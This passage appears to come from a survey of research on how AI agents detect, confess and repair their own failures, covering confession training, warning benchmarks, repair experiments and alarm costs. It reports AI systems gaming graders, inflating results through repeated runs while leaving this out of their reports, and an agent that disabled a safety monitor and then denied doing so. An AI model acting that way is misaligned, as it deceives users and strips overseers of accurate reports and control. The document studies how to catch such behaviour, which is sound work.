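These results may help explain why *Cross-Context Review* found so little advantage in reviewing work in a fresh session. Song planted the errors in that experiment, and Khullar and colleagues often found no bias on this kind of material. A better test would let the model make its own mistakes and then compare the two forms of review.

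### Training a model to confess

A system that judges its own failures fairly may still not report them. Dip and colleagues saw this when agents passed on figures that a reviewer had already flagged. Training can encourage this behaviour, because rewarding a model for answers that look good gives it little incentive to point out their faults.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this conflict. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, the confession, when a system message requests one after the main answer. The confession has three parts:

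1. A list of the instructions and aims, stated or implied, that the answer should have met.
2. An assessment of whether the answer met each of them, with evidence.
3. Any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Willison (2026) quotes four of the researchers, who compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

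In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model doesn't count the words properly, but it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a careless grader that the lengths are right. In the confession, the model reports that it did not meet this requirement and that the first sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words.

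OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader for both its main answers and its confessions. The model increasingly exploited the grader's mistakes in its main answers, whose true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent invented one. This is an assumption, and it may not hold for a more capable model that can easily invent convincing accounts.

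### What a rate of 4.4% means

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model misbehaved and then did not confess was 4.4%. It is easy to read this as "the model hides 4.4% of its misbehaviour", but the denominator is all cases, including those in which the model behaved well:

share of all cases hidden = P(misbehaves) × (1 − P(confesses | misbehaves))

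A model that misbehaves in 44% of cases and hides a tenth of those failures would score 4.4%, the same as a model that misbehaves in 8.8% of cases and hides half of them. The first model fails more often but is much more honest about its failures.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's study, reports that when the model had misbehaved, it confessed at least half of the time in 11 of 12 evaluations and less than half of the time in the other. That is a much weaker result than the 4.4% figure suggests.

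The summary also gives a breakdown for five tests of whether a model states invented facts (hallucination). The shares add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not account for the rest.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model confessed in 39.2 / (39.2 + 2.9) = 93% of cases where it had hallucinated and in 11.0 / (11.0 + 42.2) = 21% of cases where it had not. At these rates, if 5% of a service's answers contained a hallucination, only about 19% of confessions would concern a real one.

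The scores also cover only detection, since they don't show whether the model named the right cause.

### Failures that a model cannot confess

OpenAI found that most missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. Confession training encourages the model to report mistakes it has detected, but doesn't give it a new way to detect others.

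The revenue example is a failure of this kind. By step 7, the writer has a figure with no year and a question about 2025. If it confessed honestly, it would list "state the revenue for 2025" as an aim and report that its answer met it. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues studied may have been in the same position when they invented answers from incomplete tool results.

A confession also comes right after the model's own answer, which is where Khullar and colleagues found models too lenient. Rewards for honesty may counteract this bias. To find out, testers would have to give the same model the same answers in a new conversation and compare what it reports in each case.

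Confession training changes the weights that also produce the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) argues that this could make the model worse at its ordinary work. The concern is reasonable, given that Nguyen and colleagues made most of their models easier to attack by training them to recognise compromised replies. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model answers, so training the reviewer cannot change the answers. OpenAI calls its own work on confessions a proof of concept on a limited scale, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

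### Whether agents volunteer a warning

Users rarely know when to ask an agent whether it has failed, so it matters what the agent reports unprompted. Chen and Arifuzzaman test this in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* with DiscRun-Bench, a benchmark in which agents prepare real datasets on subjects such as rainfall, share prices and food inspections. The data contains traps, including unconverted units, gaps in coverage and contradictory sources.

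In one task, the agent has to calculate monthly returns for the S&P 500 share index from a file that lists many companies on each row. An agent that reads only the first company in each row would produce a normal-looking table for the wrong set of shares. This error would be easier to miss than a crash, which somebody would investigate.

The benchmark scores each run twice. One program compares the agent's values with the correct ones, and another searches its written answer for signs that it mentioned the relevant trap. To pass, an agent must succeed at both. Each dataset also comes with several versions of the request. One doesn't mention any trap, to test whether the agent discovers it, while others point to a trap to test whether the agent can deal with it.

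Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned about 74% of the relevant problems in its usual working loop. When Chen and Arifuzzaman changed the loop so that the model had to ask about possible hazards, the share rose to 90% and its average task score improved by roughly a quarter. Most of the gain came from asking before the work began and from fewer formatting mistakes. A later round of self-criticism and retrying contributed only about 6%. They conclude that models fail to mention bad data largely because they aren't asked about it.

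As in Tsui's result for "Wait", a small prompt brought out an ability the model already had. However, searching for keywords is a crude way to recognise a warning. In one run, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation without applying them in its code. Marking that answer by keywords alone would credit the agent for a warning it had not acted on.

More warnings do not always make a report better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors then reviewed the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. According to the study, the agents' reviews of their own drafts raised many of the problems that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One expert, quoted in R&D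 World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, found the text so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. A benchmark that counted caveats would have rated these reports highly, so testers should check whether a reader can tell from the report which result is unreliable and why.

### Overstated results

The clearest evidence that a system recognised a problem and didn't report it comes from runs in which its reasoning was recorded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such runs from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. The test compared their work with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

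Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances of a lucky score. In the transcripts, both recognised that this would falsely inflate their results, and Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

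Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements. Sol's report didn't mention them. Both reports also described the models' methods as more original than the models' own reasoning had indicated. Owen and Bye point out that the problem was what the reports left out, and that they said nothing directly untrue. A grader that checked each sentence against the trace would therefore find little wrong.

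It is unclear whether the models meant to mislead anyone. Owen and Bye consider cheating, confusion and incoherent behaviour all possible. For failure analysis, the explanation matters less than the fact that the report left out information that was in the trace. A developer who relies on an agent's summary will therefore miss failures that a reader of the full trace could find. This is one test on a single task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

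Agents can also deny a failure. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor from a program and then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Finding out where the report was lost

Testers can separate these weaknesses by asking about the same failure in several ways. Suppose the writer in the revenue example receives the dated 2024 report and still presents the figure as 2025 revenue. The testers first check whether the answer warns the user, as it should now that the evidence was available. They then make two copies of the run. In one, they ask in the same conversation whether the answer has any problems. In the other, they give the question, the report and the answer to the same model in a fresh conversation.

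| Warns the user unprompted | Admits the problem when asked | Finds the problem in a fresh conversation | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | It doesn't volunteer what it can recognise |
| No | No | Yes | It judges its own work too leniently, or hides the problem |
| No | No | No | It can't detect the problem |

The second row has two possible explanations. If the model's recorded reasoning mentions the wrong year before the model denies any problem, leniency is unlikely. If the reasoning doesn't mention the year, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

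The failures should be ones the model produced itself, since planted text may not trigger the bias. The benchmark should also ask the same questions after correct answers, as a control.

The confession rate is calculated only from failed runs, so 400 runs with a 5% failure rate provide just 20 cases. Even if the model confesses in all 20, the Wilson interval is still consistent with it hiding nearly one failure in six.

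## Using a diagnosis to repair the system

A diagnosis is useful if the system fails less often after someone acts on it. Accuracy scores can't show this, because an agent may be unable to act on a correct diagnosis, and a second attempt may succeed by luck after a wrong diagnosis. Testers therefore have to attempt the repair and compare the result with repairs attempted without the diagnosis.

### The basic experiment

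Testers restart the same failed runs from the same point, with the same number of steps left, and change only the note that the agent receives. For the revenue example, the notes could be:

| Note | Example | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent simply tries again | How often a new attempt succeeds by itself |
| Random diagnosis | "The writer left out the currency", taken from another failed run | Compared with no note: the effect of any warning, right or wrong |
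| Own diagnosis | "The writer made up the number" | Compared with the random one: the value of what the system found out |
| Reference diagnosis | "The search returned the 2024 report, and the memory dropped the year" | Compared with its own: how much a better diagnosis could add |

If the agent usually fails even with the reference diagnosis, better diagnosis won't help much until the agent gets better at acting on it.

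The condition without a note matters because agents vary from run to run. In *AskALCF* (2026), a study of a support assistant for supercomputer users, about a quarter of the answers changed when the researchers ran the same system again without repairing it. Even a random diagnosis can help. Tyen and colleagues had a model correct its puzzle solutions, and on most tasks it fixed about half as many errors when given a random error location as when given the true one.

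Testers should also separate what went wrong from what to do instead. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave two older models feedback on rejected moves in 50 text games. Feedback with the location of the error, the value found there and a list of allowed alternatives raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points. Without the list, the success rate stayed close to that with an ordinary error message. A reference diagnosis that includes the correct action may therefore work mainly because it reveals the next move.

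### Own, borrowed and human diagnoses

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close to the full experiment. They took 144 failed runs in which an agent based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet operated a desktop computer, and let the agent try again either from just before the mistake or from where the failed run had stopped, after 50 steps. The table gives the share of tasks it then completed.

| Diagnosis | Restarted before the mistake | Continued after step 50 |
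|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| The agent's own | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Human reference | 31.9% | 29.2% |

In both versions, the agent's own diagnosis rescued only two more runs than no diagnosis did. The human reference more than doubled the success rate, but about 70% of the runs still failed.

Gemini's result is harder to interpret. It identified both the right step and the right kind of error in only 19.4% of the runs, yet its diagnoses produced 81% of the improvement that human diagnoses did in the first version and 54% in the second. Roughly correct diagnoses may be good enough, or a detailed note may help regardless of its content. A random diagnosis in the same format would have distinguished between these explanations, but the study didn't include one. The notes also differed in format, and in the first version Gemini's diagnosis determined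 where the agent restarted. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the results as a comparison of whole packages rather than of the diagnoses alone.

### What happens with the wrong diagnosis

Wrong feedback can still improve a prompt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve a prompt by studying its answers to sample questions. Replacing the correct answers with wrong ones did not significantly reduce the gains on any of three test sets, although the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. They suggest that the revisions mostly improved general things such as the answer format, and seldom used anything specific to a question.

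*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. Small models revised their own instructions after seeing either the failure they had to repair or another failure of the same category. Seeing the failure they had to repair, rather than the other one, raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and by 6.7 points for Phi-4-mini, though the increase for Phi-4-mini was not statistically significant. An agent that revised its own helper code gained nothing.

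The same study examined public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, a model reads the log of one failed task and proposes an improvement. In 12 of 145 modifications, the new version solved the task that had prompted the change, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Yet the best score in the main run rose from 20% to 50%. In a simulation where changes helped and harmed equally often and the system kept the better versions, the best score typically reached 51%. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the diagnoses were good. The proposals were meant to be general, though, so some may have helped with other tasks.

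Repairs can also break things that worked. When Qwen3-4B revised a sound set of instructions, in 52% of cases it repaired the failure it had seen, but its overall score fell by 19 points. The loss was largest when it rewrote the line that kept answers short and in the required format. The repair experiment should therefore include runs that succeeded before the repair.

A diagnosis may save work even when it doesn't raise the success rate. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) reports about the same accuracy with and without a diagnosis, but the method had to search only a tenth as many possible fixes when it had a diagnosis.

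### Learning from a past failure

Repairing one run is less useful than preventing the same failure next time. The second half of BenchTrace tests this. Huang and colleagues show an agent a recorded run that contains a certain kind of failure, followed by up to nine other runs that don't contain it. The agent can store lessons from all of them. It then takes over another recorded run, which the researchers have cut off just before the same kind of failure occurred. Without the cut, the agent might never reach the situation where it could repeat the mistake. The main score is

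failure avoidance rate = test runs in which the agent avoids the failure / all test runs

A program compares what the agent sees after the cut with what the original agent saw during the failure, and uses this to decide whether the agent avoided the failure. The program was right in 81.8% of the 132 cases on which a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed. The researchers left out another 48 cases where the two disagreed, so the program is probably less accurate on difficult cases.

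On text adventures with Qwen3-32B, an agent that learned nothing from earlier runs avoided 30.1% of the failures, while agents using the six learning methods avoided between 29.0% and 43.1%. With GPT-4.1, the best method avoided 32.2%, compared with 31.3% without learning.

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons. The table shows how often agents avoided a failure when the test run continued the run in which they saw it.

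| Method | Failure shown just before the test | Nine other runs in between |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| EvoTest (rewrites its instructions and keeps a memory) | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| ReMem (selects what to keep in memory) | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Forgetting may not explain EvoTest's drop, because the rate also fell for the agent without learning, which had nothing to forget. The later test cases may have been harder, or there may have been too few to give a reliable rate. The percentages in the last column would fit about a dozen cases per method. Still, EvoTest's lead over the agent without learning shrank from 25 points to 8, which is some evidence of forgetting, while ReMem's lead grew.

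Lessons can also be too specific. After one detective game, an agent noted which rooms to enter and in what order, which is no use in another game. "Read any documents you acquire" would have applied to other games too. For the revenue example, "check that the report's year matches the question" is a better lesson than "don't use the 2024 report". More investigation may not produce better lessons, since *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) found that a larger budget for diagnosis added little on new tasks.

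Huang and colleagues tested whether good diagnoses help by comparing avoidance rates with the models' answers about the original failure, for mistakes confined to a single step. When the model had detected, located and explained the failure correctly, agents avoided it in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% otherwise. Correct detection alone made no significant difference. Agents avoided the failure slightly less often when the location was right (34.6%) than when it was wrong (39.6%).

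The location group includes the fully correct answers. Without them, the avoidance rate works out to only about 21% when the model found the right place but gave the wrong explanation. That could be because a convincing but wrong explanation led agents to change the wrong thing. But the comparison can't show that correct diagnoses caused the better results, because failures that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid. Giving some agents the reference diagnosis and others a random one would show whether correct diagnoses improve results.

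### Restarting at the right moment

A controller can also use a diagnosis just to decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues tested this with their measurements of an agent's chance of success after each step. A restart after step t gives up the chance V(h_t) of succeeding by continuing, and gains the chance R that a fresh attempt succeeds in the steps that remain. They restarted at the first step where

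R − V(h_t) ≥ 0.10

On the tasks that the agent solved only sometimes, this raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge named lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. The judges often restarted failed runs too late, with o3 doing so after 44 steps on average. The two GPT-6 judges would also have interrupted most of the successful runs, because they flagged mistakes in those runs.

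The comparison favours the measured point, because the calculation assumes that a controller using it never interrupts a successful run. Nobody could use such a controller in practice, since measuring one run takes hundreds of continuations. The figure of 0.57 is better understood as what a very good alarm could achieve. In 240 real restarts from the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, which is less than the predicted 45% but more than the 26% it would have achieved by continuing. For the weaker second agent, the calculated gain was only 0.05.

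### Whether AgenTracer's gains contradict this

*AgenTracer* reports that diagnoses do help. Its small model, trained to find the decisive step, reads a failed run without knowing the correct answer, and the system receives the model's reasoning before its next attempt. The abstract reports gains of 4.8 to 14.2%, and the process runs for up to three rounds. In an example much like the revenue case, a system named the wrong region as having the highest sales. *AgenTracer*'s model traced the mistake to a file with the wrong date, fetched at step 2, while the untrained version of the model attributed it to a coding error at step 6.

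The two results don't directly conflict. Shen and colleagues used only the judge's step number, as a signal to start again, so the restarted agent never saw an explanation. *AgenTracer* gave the system an explanation and another full attempt. An explanation can help even if the step it points to is too late for a good restart.

It is less certain that the explanations caused the gains, because *AgenTracer* describes no comparison with plain retries or random diagnoses. Suppose a system solves 60% of its tasks, and each retry of a failed task succeeds 10% of the time. Retrying each failure up to three times would raise the system's success rate to about 71% without any diagnosis, a gain within the reported range.

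But luck may not explain the gains either. CRITIC, an older feedback method that *AgenTracer* tested in the same way, lowered one system's accuracy by up to 5.5%. Accuracy could not have fallen if the system kept every success, so it probably attempted solved tasks again as well. In that case, plain retries would bring no gain on average, and more of the gains came from *AgenTracer*'s feedback. Testing retries without feedback would show which explanation is right.

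Rahman and colleagues used diagnosis without interrupting runs. They trained a small model, Scout, on people's labels of first mistakes. Scout scores several finished attempts at a task and keeps the highest-scoring one. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. Wrongly rejecting a good attempt does little harm if another good one is available, but the agent has to do the task several times.

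### Repeating the same fault after a repair

With injected faults, a developer can check a repair directly. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a tool that runs the agent up to three times:

1. In the clean run, it records every reply from the agent's tools.
2. In the faulty run, it replays those replies but changes one of them, for example by replacing a current figure with an old one.
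3. In the repaired run, the developer adds a possible fix, and the tool injects the identical fault again.

The tool confirms the fix if every check that failed in the second run passes in the third. Mazumder and Lia tried several fixes on an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, with ten scenarios for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Passed without a fix | With automatic retries | With all fixes combined |
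|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Old data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retries solved the timeouts but didn't help with old data, which produces no error to trigger a retry. The combined fixes handled timeouts less well than retries alone, so developers should test the exact combination they plan to use. Small differences in results mean little, because the agent without any fix passed 77 of the 120 scenarios in one experiment and 72 in another.

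The result for denied permissions is probably too good, because the injector allows the second attempt, whereas a real lack of permission would block it again. Mazumder and Lia also warn that a confirmed fix covers only one fault in one scenario. In the revenue example, a developer might add a check that compares the report's year with the year in the question. The repaired agent should pass when the 2024 report is swapped in, but it should also still answer a question about 2024 and handle old reports in other tasks.

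### When an alarm should stop a run

Suppose the research agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. An alarm stops a run so a person can check it. A wrong answer that reaches the user costs 200, and stopping a good run costs 10. For simplicity, a failure caught in time costs nothing. The table compares three invented alarm settings with never stopping and always stopping. The loose setting has the same 90% hit rate and 40% false-alarm rate as the example system used earlier to explain scoring.

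| Setting | Failures caught | Good runs stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 25 | 19 | 5,190 |
| Medium | 35 | 95 | 3,950 |
| Loose | 45 | 380 | 4,800 |
| Stop every run | 50 | 950 | 9,500 |

The medium setting is cheapest. If M is the cost of a missed failure and F the cost of a false alarm, stopping a run pays when the chance that it will fail is above

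F / (M + F)

which is 10/210, or 4.8%. At the loose setting, 10.6% of all alarms are right, which seems good enough. But moving from medium to loose adds 295 alarms, of which only 10 (3.4%) are right, so the extra alarms cost more than they save. If stopping a good run cost 50 instead of 10, the strict setting would be cheapest.

The calculation changes if an alarm triggers an automatic restart instead of a human check. Suppose a restart rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 5% of good ones. The strict setting then reduces failures from 50 to about 46. The loose setting rescues 9 runs but spoils 19, so failures rise to 60 even though the alarm catches 90% of the runs that would have failed without a restart. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found the same problem in real agents, with intervention doing the most harm where agents usually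 succeeded. For one agent, the researchers calculated that intervention would help only if more than 74% of runs would fail without it.

An alarm that stops many runs that would have succeeded can still help when failures are common and the restart keeps useful work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor for a coding agent that solved 66.6% of its tasks. They used a setting that stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch after each alarm left the success rate almost unchanged, at 66.8%, but letting the new attempt inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes raised it to 71.8%. A much stricter setting, which stopped about 5% of good runs, was better for saving money, cutting computing work by 15% to 20% across four models.

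The right setting can also change within a run, because some steps are more dangerous than others. If the agent were about to make a payment and a missed failure cost 2,000, the loose setting would cost 13,800 per 1,000 runs. Having a person check every payment would cost 9,500, so the developer should require approval whether or not the alarm goes off.
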